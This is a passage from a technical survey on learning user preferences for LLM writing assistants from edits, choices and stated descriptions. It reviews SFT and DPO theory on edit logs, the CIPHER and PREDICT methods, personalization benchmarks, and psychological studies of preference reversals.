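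$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi^*(y' \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}$$

The Bradley–Terry form follows in a few steps. A log can contain the pair $y$ and $y'$ for two reasons: either the system drafted $y$ and she changed it to $y'$, or it drafted $y'$ and she changed it to $y$. Leaving out $x$ for brevity, the probability that $y'$ is the edited version is

$$P(y' \succ y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,q(y' \mid y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,q(y' \mid y) + \pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\,q(y \mid y')}$$

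The balance equation lets us replace $q(y' \mid y)$ with $\pi^*(y')$ and $q(y \mid y')$ with $\pi^*(y)$. When we then substitute the formula for $\pi^*$, every $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancels:

$$P(y' \succ y) = \frac{e^{-c(y')/\alpha}}{e^{-c(y')/\alpha} + e^{-c(y)/\alpha}} = \sigma\left(\frac{c(y) - c(y')}{\alpha}\right)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, with the negative edit cost as the reward and $1/\alpha$ as the rationality parameter. Misra and colleagues' main text omits the division by α (which they write as β), but their appendix includes it and the derivation requires it. The omission changes the probabilities but not the form of the model. With α = 0.1 and a cost difference of 0.3, the correct formula gives 95% and the main text's formula gives 57%. Their proof uses a version of DPO without the α in $s(y)$, but their experiments used the standard version, so the guarantee doesn't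 strictly apply to the experiments.

They also assume that, whatever the draft, the user will turn it into the best possible email with probability at least $\gamma$. A thorough editor has a high $\gamma$.

An invented example shows why thoroughness matters for SFT. Suppose an assistant can write only short or long emails. It currently writes long ones 90% of the time, but an ideal assistant would write short ones 90% of the time. The table gives how often each user makes each change, and how often the assistant would write short emails after training on an unlimited number of that user's edits. The table uses the version of DPO from the proof.

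| User | Cuts a long draft | Lengthens a short draft | Short emails after SFT | Short emails after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 80% | 8.9% | 81% | 90% |
| Partial | 20% | 2.2% | 28% | 90% |
| Partial, dislikes typing | 20% | 0.5% | 28% | 98% |

SFT reproduces the mixture of emails that the user sends. A partial editor sends most long drafts unchanged, so SFT learns to write mostly long emails. DPO uses only the drafts she changed and the direction of each change. The first two users cut drafts nine times as readily as they lengthen them, so DPO recovers the ideal from either user's edits.

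The balance equation doesn't hold for the third user. She would also like one email in ten to be long, but she seldom lengthens an email because that takes more effort than cutting one. DPO therefore overestimates how strongly she prefers short emails. The equation can hold for people who are reluctant to edit, but only if they are equally reluctant in both directions. Misra and colleagues' example of a user who satisfies it doesn't test this condition, because her choice of final text doesn't depend on the draft and every change takes her the same effort.

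Their three theorems state the trade-offs more generally:

- **SFT** has a remaining error that more data can't remove. The guarantee is weaker the further the original LLM is from the ideal, and stronger the more thoroughly people edit.
- **DPO** has no such remainder, and its guarantee doesn't depend on how thorough people are. It does depend on the balance equation, and on the logged pairs covering the kinds of email that the trained LLM might write. The worse the coverage, the more edits it needs.
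- **The cost method** has no such remainder either, and it doesn't need the balance equation. It needs more edits if the cost function is complicated or if the original LLM rarely writes what the ideal one would.

SFT works well when editors are thorough or the LLM is already close to the ideal. DPO works well when editors fix only part of a response, if the log's coverage is broad enough. The cost method is the best choice when the other two do badly and edit costs follow a simple pattern.

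SFT can also overcome its limit if the developer repeats the training. Misra and colleagues prove in an appendix that the system approaches the ideal if it repeatedly writes new drafts and learns from the edits to them. With the partial editor in the table, the share of short emails rises from 10% to 28% after one round, 42% after two and 52% after three, and passes 80% after nine. This works only if the user keeps correcting drafts as they improve, and she might stop once they are good enough.

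### Tests with simulated editors

Misra and colleagues tested SFT and DPO on summaries and emails. An LLM, Qwen 3 32B, played the user. It followed a hidden list of preferences that depended on the type of source text, and the assistant, Llama 3.1 8B, had to infer from the request which preferences applied. Thorough users edited to satisfy every preference on the list, while partial users edited to satisfy a random selection each time. The logs held 20,000 summaries and 10,000 emails for each kind of user.

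The trained assistants then handled 200 new requests in each of three runs, always for thorough users. The table shows the average edit cost, which is the number of changes divided by the length of the draft. "Thorough" and "partial" refer to the users whose edits the assistant learned from.

| Method | Summaries, thorough | Summaries, partial | Emails, thorough | Emails, partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
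| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| SFT and DPO losses combined | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching between trained LLMs | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

The SFT results for summaries fit the theory well. Training on thorough users' edits nearly halved the cost, while training on partial users' edits hardly reduced it. The summaries give weaker evidence that DPO learns better than SFT from partial editors. DPO's lead, 0.83 against 0.93, is well within the margin of ±0.19 on the SFT figure. The lead disappeared when a different LLM, Llama 3.3 70B, simulated the user in the test, with costs of 0.78 for DPO and 0.77 for SFT. The email results are stronger evidence. DPO's cost was 0.34 whichever users it had learned from, and it beat SFT with partial editors in both tests.

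The theory doesn't explain why DPO did worse on summaries after learning from thorough editors than it did after learning from partial ones or with no training. DPO also tended to repeat itself until it reached the length limit. Misra and colleagues cut such repetition from every method's output before scoring, which may have affected the results.

Combining the two losses gave by far the best summaries. This may be partly because the SFT term stops the preferred reply from becoming less likely during training, which happened in the earlier example of DPO. But the combination did worse than DPO alone on emails from partial editors. Misra and colleagues suggest they may have weighted the SFT term poorly.

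Their other remedy is to keep all three trained LLMs (SFT, DPO and the combination) and let the new user's edits decide between them. In round $t$, the system uses the LLM $k$ with the lowest value of

$$\frac{C_k}{N_k} - b\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_k}}$$

where $C_k$ is the total edit cost of that LLM's drafts so far, $N_k$ is the number of times the system has used it, and $b$ controls how much the system experiments. The second term gives an LLM that it has seldom tried another chance. Although the researchers didn't train on edit cost, they used it here to choose between LLMs. Experimenting has a price, since some of the 200 requests go to the worse ones.

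Misra and colleagues also report how far each method fell behind the best one in its worst setting. The gap was 0.58 for SFT and 0.87 for DPO, but only 0.161 for the combined losses and 0.159 for switching. The last two figures have margins of 0.01 and 0.04, so they are too close to separate. Both are larger than the gaps between the averages in the table, which are at most 0.15 for the combined losses and 0.08 for switching, perhaps because the researchers took the worst gap in each run before averaging. With the second simulated user, the gaps were 0.096 for the combined losses and 0.086 for switching, which are also too close to separate.

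The partial editors were probably easier to learn from than real ones. They ignored different preferences each time, so every preference appeared in some of their edits. A real person who finds the greeting too trivial to delete will leave it in every time. SFT would then train the model to write the greeting, and DPO would have no pair that shows she dislikes it.

### What edit distance leaves out

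Edit distance counts changed words, which is a poor measure of how much the changes matter. Replacing "Tuesday" with "Thursday" in a 200-word email scores only 1/200, or 0.005, though the wrong day could make someone miss a meeting. Moving a 60-word paragraph takes one drag of the mouse but can score as high as 0.6, because the standard measure counts the move as 60 deletions and 60 insertions.

Dividing the number of edits by the length of the draft favours long drafts. Suppose the user wants a particular 100-word email. A 200-word draft that contains it needs 100 deletions, so it scores 100/200, or 0.5. A 50-word draft that contains half of it needs 50 insertions, so it scores 50/50, or 1. An assistant that minimises this score will favour a draft twice as long as she wants over one half as long, even if she prefers short emails. Misra and colleagues' analysis doesn't depend on this measure,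 so a developer could replace it with one that reflects the time she spends editing or the importance of each change.

Any measure of how much a user edits will miss the mistakes she doesn't notice. An email with the wrong date counts as needing no edits if she sends it unread, as does one with a plausible invented detail that she overlooks. An LLM that learns to minimise edits might therefore get better at writing emails that look right even when they contain mistakes.

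### Edits by real people

In machine translation, people's corrections have been useful as comparisons. Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024) note in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* that people's choices between two translations are less reliable than some other kinds of feedback, such as ratings out of five. A correction may be a more reliable comparison, because the editor wrote the new version to improve on the old one. Training on pairs of original and corrected translations moved the model towards translations like the corrected ones, and worked best after SFT on the corrected translations. Combining SFT and DPO also helped on Misra and colleagues' summaries.

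Translators base their corrections mostly on the source text, which the system also has, but other editors often know things the system doesn't. If a user adds "as we agreed on the phone" to a draft email, an assistant that learns to reproduce her version may start mentioning phone calls that never happened.

Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, found that such additions are common in medicine. They studied 30,000 visits for which an AI system had drafted a note from the conversation and a clinician had then edited it. An LLM flagged 57% of the notes as containing at least one clinical edit that the system's inputs didn't support. One of the researchers checked 20 and agreed with 80% of the flags, which gives an estimate of about 46%. With so few checks, the true figure could plausibly be from a third to just over a half, and the estimate leaves out any notes that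 the LLM failed to flag. All the researchers have ties to Abridge, a company that makes this kind of software.

These edits may have been correct. A clinician might add a recent test result that nobody mentioned during the visit. But a model can't derive the result from the conversation, so training it to reproduce the edited note teaches it to make up results.

To measure the harm, Jeong and colleagues used a public set of hospital records and simulated the edits, because real clinicians' edits are not publicly available. Three small LLMs each summarised patients' hospital stays. A larger one, GPT-5.5, then revised the drafts to match the content and style of the summaries clinicians had written at the time. Nurse practitioners reviewed 25 of these edits and judged them all reasonable.

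SFT on the revised drafts made all three models write summaries more like the clinicians', but less faithful to the records. Their accuracy scores fell from 3.39 to 1.94, 2.92 to 1.95 and 2.32 to 2.14 on a five-point scale. The researchers then split each revision into its separate changes, used GPT-5.5 to identify those the records didn't support, and undid them before training. Models trained on the filtered revisions kept much of the improvement and lost little or no accuracy. Nurse practitioners also compared summaries for ten patients. They found the original model's summary more faithful than the one from unfiltered training in eight cases, and the summary from filtered training at least as faithful as the original model's in nine.

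They tested only SFT. DPO might be more vulnerable to the same problem, because it trains on the differences between the draft and the edited version, including any unsupported details the edit added.

Filtering is harder when the aim is to learn one person's preferences. The same LLM also sorted personal edits, such as those reflecting a clinician's liking for bullet points, from edits that would improve the notes for everyone. Its labels matched the experts' on only 13 of 25 edits, and the experts themselves were unanimous on only 16. Jeong and colleagues tried discarding the personal edits because they wanted a better model for all clinicians. An email assistant should keep personal edits, since deleted greetings and shortened paragraphs show what its user likes.

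## Can a system put into words what a person has only shown?

An email assistant that learns from edits can store what it learns as a sentence, such as "prefers short emails without a greeting". The assistant only has to add this sentence to the prompt. Unlike the training methods in the previous section, this leaves the LLM unchanged, so the developer doesn't need a separate model for each user. The user can also read the sentence and correct it. Choices, edits and demonstrations can all lead to such sentences, so the system can keep everything it learns about the user in the same form as the user's own statements.

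### From an edit to a description

Gao and colleagues call their framework PRELUDE and their method CIPHER. When the user asks for an email, CIPHER goes through these steps:

1. It converts the request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and uses the numbers to find the most similar past requests. Each of those has a description of her preference stored with it.
2. If it retrieves several descriptions, the LLM merges them into one.
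3. The LLM writes a draft with the description in its prompt.
4. The user edits the draft, and CIPHER calculates the edit cost.
5. If the cost is above a threshold, the LLM compares the two versions and describes the preference that best explains the changes. Otherwise, CIPHER keeps the description it used for the draft.
6. It stores the description with the numbers for this request.

If a user cuts a paragraph from an email to a friend, CIPHER's LLM might write "prefers short, informal emails". CIPHER should then retrieve that description for her next email to a friend, but not for a report to her boss. If her edits fall below a threshold, CIPHER keeps the description it used for the draft, because an LLM that had to explain a missing edit would conclude that she has no preference. But this means that a draft she sends unread counts as evidence for that description.

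Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on 200 summaries and 200 emails. GPT-4 wrote the drafts and played the user, whose hidden preference depended on the type of source text. For emails about a personal problem, for example, the preference was "informal, conversational, short, no closing". The assistant didn't know the source type. The table gives the total amount of editing over 200 rounds, in tokens (the words and word fragments that LLMs process), averaged over three runs.

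| What the assistant used | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One description for all requests, updated every round | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Five similar past edits, as examples | 38,560 | 32,405 |
| CIPHER, with five retrieved descriptions | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| The true preference | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced editing by 32% for summaries and 68% for emails. Using a single description for all requests made summaries worse than no learning, probably because an assistant with the wrong description produces text further from what the user wants than an assistant with none.

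Text written with CIPHER still needed about five times as much editing as text written with the true preference. CIPHER's descriptions of preferences were also often wrong. For summaries, only 48% were closer to the right preference than to the preference for any other type of text, compared with 20% for random guessing.

Seven acquaintances of the researchers also compared pairs of summaries, and by majority vote preferred CIPHER's to the one based on past edits in 11 of 15 pairs. Three people then edited summaries to fit a preference the researchers gave them, rather than their own taste. They left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 77% of those written from the true preference.

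### Testing a description before keeping it

CIPHER writes its description after looking once at a single edit. In *PREDICT*, Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2024) argue that this produces generic descriptions, and they add three steps.

First, the system does the task with its description in the prompt and compares the result with what the user wrote. If the two differ, the LLM revises the description and tries again, up to three times. Second, the system splits the description into parts, so that it can drop "no greeting" without losing "short". Third, the LLM rates how well several of the user's texts fit each part, from −2 (strongly contradicts) to +2 (strongly confirms), and the system drops any part that averages below 0.25 over at least two texts. If three of the user's emails score +2, +1 and +1 for "short", that part averages 1.33 and stays. If they score +2, −2 and 0 for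 "no greeting", that part averages 0 and the system drops it.

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues also found problems with the PRELUDE test. Edit distance varied widely even between texts written from the same preference, and correlated only weakly with the quality of the inferred description. Some hidden preferences, such as "skillful foreshadowing", hardly affected the text. Editing also pulled the simulated user's text towards the assistant's draft. So in their own test, the simulated user writes each text from scratch, giving a demonstration instead of an edit. An LLM then rates how clearly each of the user's true preferences shows in the assistant's writing, again from −2 to +2. GPT-4o played both roles, and the assistant saw five texts from each user.

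| What the assistant used | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | −1.49 | −1.07 |
| CIPHER, with one retrieved description | −0.58 | −0.04 |
| CIPHER's approach with PREDICT's prompts | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| PREDICT | 0.78 | 1.10 |
| The user's past texts, as examples | 1.07 | 1.11 |
| PREDICT and the past texts | 1.32 | 1.64 |
| The true preference | 1.68 | 1.84 |

The paper's headline result is a 41% improvement over CIPHER, measured in points on a scale where 0 is an assistant that knows nothing about the user and 100 is one that knows the true preference. On average, CIPHER scores about 32 and PREDICT about 73. The third row, which uses the new prompt wording without the three new steps, scores 63. So about 31 of the 41 points came from the wording and only about 10 from the new steps, which also used about six times as many tokens.

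Checking against several texts added 1.6 points for summaries and 5.2 for emails. Splitting descriptions into parts made little difference to the average score, though results varied less between runs. PROSE, a later method in the same line of work, still uses repeated revision and checks against several writing samples.

The user's past texts did at least as well as PREDICT's descriptions. They helped most with structure, such as writing in the style of a screenplay, which is easier to show than to describe. Descriptions did better with tone, such as being sharply critical, and needed a tenth as many tokens when the assistant was writing. Using both gave the best results, so the descriptions left out something the examples contained.

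### Does it matter how the person expressed the preference?

If written descriptions are to serve as a common form, an assistant should follow a preference equally well whether the user stated it or only showed it. PrefEval, a 2025 benchmark by Zhao and co-authors, was an early attempt to compare the two. It covers 3,000 preferences on 20 topics. The user may state a preference, or reveal it by choosing among options or through a conversation that portrays a particular kind of person. Guo, Li and colleagues object in *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) that the benchmark's dialogues centre on standalone preferences, whereas real users reveal theirs over a long history with an assistant.

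Guo and colleagues' own benchmark, RealPref, has 100 simulated users, who express each preference in four ways. The user states it directly, mentions it during a conversation about something else, implies it through style (such as a rhetorical question), or reveals it gradually by describing experiences over several conversations. Guo and colleagues tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, Qwen3-235B-A22B Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The models answered open-ended questions after a history of about 37,000 tokens, and Claude Sonnet 4 rated the answers.

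GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini did best with direct statements, worse with passing mentions and worst with the two implicit forms. Gemini and DeepSeek also did best with direct statements, but the other three forms didn't differ consistently. Llama and the larger Qwen model showed no consistent differences between the forms. Guo and colleagues suggest that some models rarely use preferences unless reminded, so the form hardly matters for them. Equal scores for every form can therefore mean that a model ignores them all.

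The implicit preferences were clear to people who saw only the relevant conversation, who picked the right answer out of four at least 96% of the time. Some answers could be guessed from the options alone, since Gemini got 56% right without seeing any conversation. Still, most of the difficulty seems to lie in finding and using the evidence within a long history.

Writing the preference down may help with that. In a small follow-up, Guo and colleagues gave the larger Qwen model either the five most relevant past exchanges or notes written by Mem0, a program that uses an LLM to summarise conversations as they happen. The scores, out of 5, measure how well the answers recognised the preference.

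| How the user expressed the preference | Relevant exchanges | Mem0's notes |
|---|---|---|
| Direct statement | 4.45 | 4.48 |
| Style | 3.89 | 4.22 |
| Experiences over several conversations | 3.70 | 4.29 |

The notes made little difference to stated preferences but closed most of the gap between stated and implied ones.

When a model has little evidence of what a person prefers, it may guess from what people with a similar background usually like. *PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) hid preferences inside everyday tasks, such as a request for help with an email that happens to mention what the user eats. Six OpenAI models (o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and its mini version, and the chat, mini and nano versions of GPT-5) answered 37–48% of the questions correctly, where guessing on the multiple-choice version would give 25%. They averaged 49% when the preference fitted a stereotype of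 the user's background and 33% when it went against one. Removing irrelevant conversations, which cut the history from 128,000 tokens to 32,000, didn't significantly help.

### When the stated preference is out of date

In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) compared explicit and implicit wording more directly. For 981 questions about simulated users, they rewrote only the parts of the conversations that expressed a preference and the assistant's replies to them. Average accuracy across 25 models was 27.9% with explicit wording, 27.0% with the original wording and 26.4% with implicit wording.

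The test is too hard for a difference of 1.5 points to show that wording hardly matters. Each question has five options, so guessing gives 20%, and the researchers kept only questions that five other LLM runs had all answered wrongly without the conversation history. On the full set of 4,245 questions, ten of the 25 models scored below 20%, and the best, Claude Opus 4.5, reached 52.8%. The models were eight from OpenAI (among them GPT-4o, GPT-5 and o3), nine Gemini models up to 3.1 Pro, and eight Claude models.

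Many of the questions also involve a preference that has changed. In one example, a user who enjoys Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and wants direct advice instead. She mentions the new job but not the change in preference, so her earlier statement, however explicit, is now misleading. When models answered wrongly, they chose the outdated preference 29% of the time on average, compared with 25% if they had spread their errors evenly over the four wrong options.

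Newer models have the same difficulty. Li and colleagues tested two of them on 200 questions, giving them only the relevant conversations. GPT-6 Astra scored 27% and Gemini 4 Argon scored 58%. Adding one sentence in which the user states the change raised those scores by 22 and 11 points, and a paraphrase of the new preference worked almost as well as its exact name. These models were much better at using a stated preference than at working out the same preference from events.

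When the same two models wrote notes on the relevant conversations and then answered from the notes alone, their scores fell to 21.5% and 42%. They were instructed to record any changed preferences, but a note can only include a change that the model detected when writing it.

It is unclear whether the models should have inferred these changes, because an LLM invented each event along with the preference that was supposed to follow from it. Most annotators chose the intended new preference in 87% of the 60 cases checked, but they knew the old preference and had the new one among five options. Li and colleagues also followed 160 people for 13 weeks and asked about preferences that a planned event might affect. Only 17.5% of the events led to large changes in two to five of the six preferences each person had listed. In the benchmark, 59% of questions involve a changed preference. An assistant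 that assumed a new preference after every new job might therefore do better on the benchmark but annoy most of its users.

### Asking the user, and training on her answer

Since a single sentence from the user helps so much, it makes sense to ask for one. GATE (generative active task elicitation), a 2023 method by Li, Tamkin and co-authors, has an LLM interview the user about what she wants. It can ask open questions, or invent borderline cases and ask her to judge them. For emails, it might ask whether she would still want a short message for bad news. DemPref, the robot method described earlier, also chooses informative questions, but only about features that someone has listed in advance, whereas an LLM can ask about something nobody listed. In GATE's tests with people, the answers were often more informative than prompts the participants wrote themselves, and participants said that the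 interview brought up considerations they hadn't thought of.

A system can also turn the user's answer into training data. An LLM judge reads "keep my emails short" and two drafts, then picks the draft that fits better. This produces a preference pair for DPO without the user comparing drafts. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues mention that inferred descriptions can be used this way too. Alternatively, the judge can score one draft at a time, and the score can serve as the reward for reinforcement learning. In both cases the judge has to interpret "short", so the statement's vagueness carries over into the training data.

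Jiang and colleagues used rewards of this kind to train Qwen3-4B, a small model, on 18,000 questions about simulated users with known preferences. Four-fifths of the questions were multiple-choice, and the model received a reward for choosing the right option. For the rest, the model wrote its own answer, and three copies of GPT-5-Chat judged whether the answer reflected the user's written preference.

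| Model | Multiple-choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat, without this training | 45.6% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, reading the whole history | 53.8% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, reading only its own notes | 55.2% | 60.7% |

The trained models' open-ended scores may be inflated, because GPT-5-Chat judged the answers in both training and testing. The multiple-choice scores don't have that problem. A model trained only on open-ended questions did worse on both kinds of test than one trained on the mixture, which suggests that the judges' rewards weren't reliable enough on their own.

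The notes in the last row are written preferences again. The model reads the history in chunks of up to 5,000 tokens and rewrites its notes after each one:

$$M_i = f(C_i, M_{i-1})$$

Here $C_i$ is the new chunk, $M_{i-1}$ is the old set of notes, and $f$ is the model. The model writes the notes without access to the question and can't exceed 2,048 tokens. Training rewards only the final answer, so it favours notes that turn out to be useful. One set recorded that the user liked outdoor activities in spring but avoided grassy areas because of a pollen allergy. The model's notes worked better than the full history, while the notes in HorizonBench worked worse. The two tests differ in many ways, but one likely reason for the opposite results is that only Jiang and colleagues trained their model to take notes.

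### How much of a preference can be written down?

Every test in this section except GATE began with a written preference, from which an LLM produced the edits, texts or conversations. In those tests, a sentence that explained the behaviour therefore always existed, whereas real people may like things for reasons that nobody can put into words.

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure how much words leave out. They collected 2.8 million texts from seven fields, including software, mathematics, journalism and fiction, with records of which ones people had accepted, given prizes or voted for. They then compared three ways of predicting those judgements:

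- **Verifiable** predictions use only checks that a program can run, such as whether new code passes its tests.
- **Articulable** predictions add criteria written in words, which an LLM applies to each text. One criterion for stories was that "micro-tension keeps pages turning".
- **Full** predictions come from a model that also trains on the texts themselves, so it can pick up patterns that no criterion describes.

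The measure of success is the chance that a method ranks a text people favoured above one they didn't, where 0.5 is guessing. For votes on stories on the website Reddit, the written criteria reached 0.665 and the full model 0.792. The articulable share is the part of the full model's advantage over guessing that the criteria also achieve:

$$\frac{0.665 - 0.5}{0.792 - 0.5} \approx 57\%$$

By this measure, words captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in software, mathematics, journalism and law, and 61–85% in humour, fiction and peer review. Single tasks vary more than these field-wide figures. In mathematics, for instance, words captured from 74% to 92%, depending on the task.

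| Judgement | Share that words captured |
|---|---|
| Readers' votes on stories | 57% |
| Citations of research papers | 58% |
| Acceptance of papers | 61% |
| Prizes for papers | 64% |
| Readers' votes on jokes | about 85% |
| Best-of lists of stories | all of it |

Experts' selections were the easiest to put into words, and community votes were the hardest. The gap also tended to grow as more people were involved in each decision.

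The researchers may have missed some criteria, so they estimated how many by checking how often a further search found a new one. If nearly every criterion the search proposes is already on the list, few are likely to be missing. For the Reddit stories, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the score from 0.607 to 0.665, and the estimated limit was 0.668. Better LLM judges would have added at most about 0.03 on any task. The researchers also tried to remove signals that predict votes but are unrelated to quality, such as the time of posting.

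Spangher and colleagues say the alternatives to tacit knowledge that they tested don't account for the remaining gap, but they don't claim that the gap is tacit knowledge. Two annotators who read texts with large gaps could often name what the texts had in common, such as novelty or a surprising twist. They found it harder to say exactly what makes a story novel, and an LLM can't reliably apply a criterion that vague. LLMs also did much of the work of finding the criteria, so the percentages don't measure how well people can explain their own choices.

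The missing part affects which text a system would choose. When the full model and the written criteria favoured different papers, the full model chose the more highly cited one 4.4 times as often as the criteria did. For stories, the ratio was only 1.5 to 1. An assistant trained on an LLM judge's reading of a written preference could drift away from whatever the words leave out, though the researchers haven't yet tested this by training a model.

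All these percentages describe judgements that many people share. The study treats individual taste as noise, so its results don't show how much of one user's preference would fit into a sentence. "Short, no greeting" is easy to write down, but what makes an email sound like her may not be, so the assistant can keep some emails she wrote alongside the description. In the PREDICT test, that combination scored highest even though the simulated users' preferences all came from a written list.

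## Do people express the same preference when they state it, choose and edit?

People don't always express the same preference when they state it, choose and edit. For example, they sometimes choose one option and then put a higher price on the other. The few studies that compare different kinds of feedback on AI responses from the same people find only partial agreement, and hardly any of those studies involve edits.

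People make mistakes, so we should expect some disagreement between what a person states, chooses and edits even if they have one stable preference. Two rounds of their choices wouldn't match perfectly either. To show that the channel (stating, choosing or editing) matters, researchers need to find more disagreement between channels than within one, or disagreement that is consistently in the same direction.

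### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found disagreement that was consistently in one direction. They offered people pairs of bets with about the same average payoff. The two bets below come from a later study of the same effect.

| Bet | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 28 in 36 | $10 | $7.78 |
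| Long shot | 3 in 36 | $100 | $8.33 |

In that study, 71% of people chose the safer bet, but when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 67% wanted more for the long shot. At least 38% must have done both, which researchers call a *preference reversal*. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, 127 of 173 participants priced the long shot higher every time they had chosen the safer bet. The opposite reversal was rare, although careless mistakes should have produced some reversals in both directions.

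The usual explanation is that the form of the answer changes how much weight people give to each feature. A price is an amount of money, so people who are setting one pay more attention to the prizes than people who are choosing. A simple version of this idea gives a bet with probability $p$ and prize $x$ the value

$$v = a \log p + b \log x$$

Of the two bets in the table, the safer one has the higher value if $a/b$ is above about 1.03, and the long shot has the higher value if $a/b$ is below that. Someone whose ratio is 1.2 when she chooses and 0.8 when she sets a price will choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the long shot, without making a mistake in either task. A different rationality parameter for each task couldn't cause this reversal. Economists use the scale test to detect this kind of mismatch between tasks.

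The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected in 1979 that the reversals occurred because people weren't trying hard enough, but they persisted when real money depended on the answers. Others suggested that people may choose A over B, B over C and C over A, or blamed the procedure for paying participants, which rewards honest prices only if people evaluate risks in a particular way.

Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman tested these ideas in 1990 by also asking people to choose between each bet and a fixed sum of money. Suppose someone chooses the safer bet but prices it at $6 and the long shot at $9. If she would rather have $8 than either bet, she has priced the long shot too high. If she prefers the long shot to $8, and $8 to the safer bet, her choices are circular. Only about 10% of reversals were circular. People had overpriced only the long shot in 66% of reversals, underpriced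 only the safer bet in 6%, and done both in 18%. The payments depended only on which bet a participant had priced higher, so the usual objection to the payment procedure didn't apply.

An email assistant could cause a similar shift by asking "How many words should this be?" The user's answer is a word count, so length may matter more to her then than when she picks between two finished drafts. This is a guess, because only two features of a bet matter, and people respond to many more in an email.

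### Rating and ranking the same responses

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) looked for a related effect in feedback on LLM responses. Some annotators rated each response from 1 to 7, while others saw two responses and picked the better one or called it a tie. The ratings implied the same result as the picks in only 41% of 500 comparisons.

Most of the mismatches involved a tie. In 45% of comparisons, one method produced a tie and the other a winner, while the two methods produced opposite winners in only 14%. They matched in the remaining 41%. That is still low, since unrelated answers would have matched about 33% of the time, given how often each method produced each result. When both methods produced a winner, it was the same one 66% of the time.

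This early result doesn't show that individuals contradict themselves, because 13 annotators gave the ratings and apparently a different 13 made the picks. Annotators who used the same method also disagreed. One person's pick matched the majority of three others about 63% of the time, counting half credit when only one side called a tie.

Bansal and colleagues also had annotators rate two responses side by side. Those ratings disagreed with the separate ratings for 58% of pairs, about as often as annotators' choices did. So the disagreement can't come only from the difference between giving a number and picking a winner. Seeing the alternative may change people's judgements, or the judgements may be noisy.

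The researchers think people attend to different qualities when they compare responses than when they rate them. In one example, annotators who compared two responses favoured the denser one and found the other dull, while those who rated them separately marked the dense one down for not following the instructions. The paper's abstract describes the opposite, with density raising ratings and accuracy deciding comparisons, so it is unclear which qualities matter more in each task.

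Which reward model looked better depended on whether people judged responses by rating or by picking. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings from GPT-3.5-Turbo and another on its picks, and used each to select the best of 64 responses. They measured how often people favoured the selected responses over those of a reference model. When people judged by picking, the reward model trained on picks raised this win rate by 11.2 percentage points, and the one trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the gains were 4.3 points for the model trained on picks and 5.0 for the one trained on ratings.

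*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports a similar mismatch between ratings and picks when LLMs act as judges, especially on hard pairs. Its human annotators were often inconsistent too, but that test measured whether their picks were consistent with one another, not whether they matched ratings.

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Leqi and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on people, since the same participants answered in several ways. All 530 had taken part two years earlier in PRISM, a study of what people want from AI responses. Each participant talked to four models side by side, without knowing which was which, on each of four kinds of topic. After each round, they ranked the models, rated them from 0 to 100, and gave the most they would pay, hypothetically, for a week's subscription to each.

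Participants' ratings and rankings agreed on the top model in 68.8% of rounds, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Across all four models, the average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.57, meaning about 79% of pairs were in the same order, ignoring ties. Ratings and willingness to pay agreed on the top model 72.3% of the time. Participants gave these answers in quick succession, which probably made the answers more consistent. But they never ranked the same four conversations twice, so we can't tell how much of the remaining disagreement was noise.

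Behaviour agreed much less with what people reported. Kirk and colleagues recorded which model each participant spoke to first after reading the opening responses, how many messages they sent it and how much they typed. These signals matched the reported favourite only about 30–39% of the time. The mismatch makes sense, since a user may type a lot to a model because it keeps misunderstanding her.

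The averages were much more consistent than individual people's answers. Average rankings, ratings and willingness to pay all put the four models in the same order, although the top two were close. A developer who wants to know which model people like best could therefore use any of the three measures. The choice matters more for an assistant that is trying to learn one user's preference.

Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o play each participant, using the person's demographic details and written descriptions of their values and what they wanted from AI. It identified the participant's favourite model only 40.1% of the time when it read their actual conversations, and 32.3% when it held the conversations itself. This is another reason to be cautious about the many experiments in earlier sections that relied on simulated users.

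### What people say matters and what they reward

Ratings and rankings are judgements of particular responses, while statements are more general. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared people's statements with their ratings, using the original PRISM data from late 2023. The 1,396 participants analysed first rated, from 0 to 100, how important various qualities of an AI's responses were to them. Seven of these qualities could be compared with later feedback: being factual, helpful, well written, safe, creative, open to several viewpoints, and in line with the participant's values. Participants then had about six conversations each. Up to four models answered the first message of each conversation, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100, producing 29,347 rated responses.

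If a participant says that facts matter more to her than other qualities do, factual responses should gain more points from her than from other people. In simplified form, Chen and colleagues modelled participant $i$'s rating of response $j$ as

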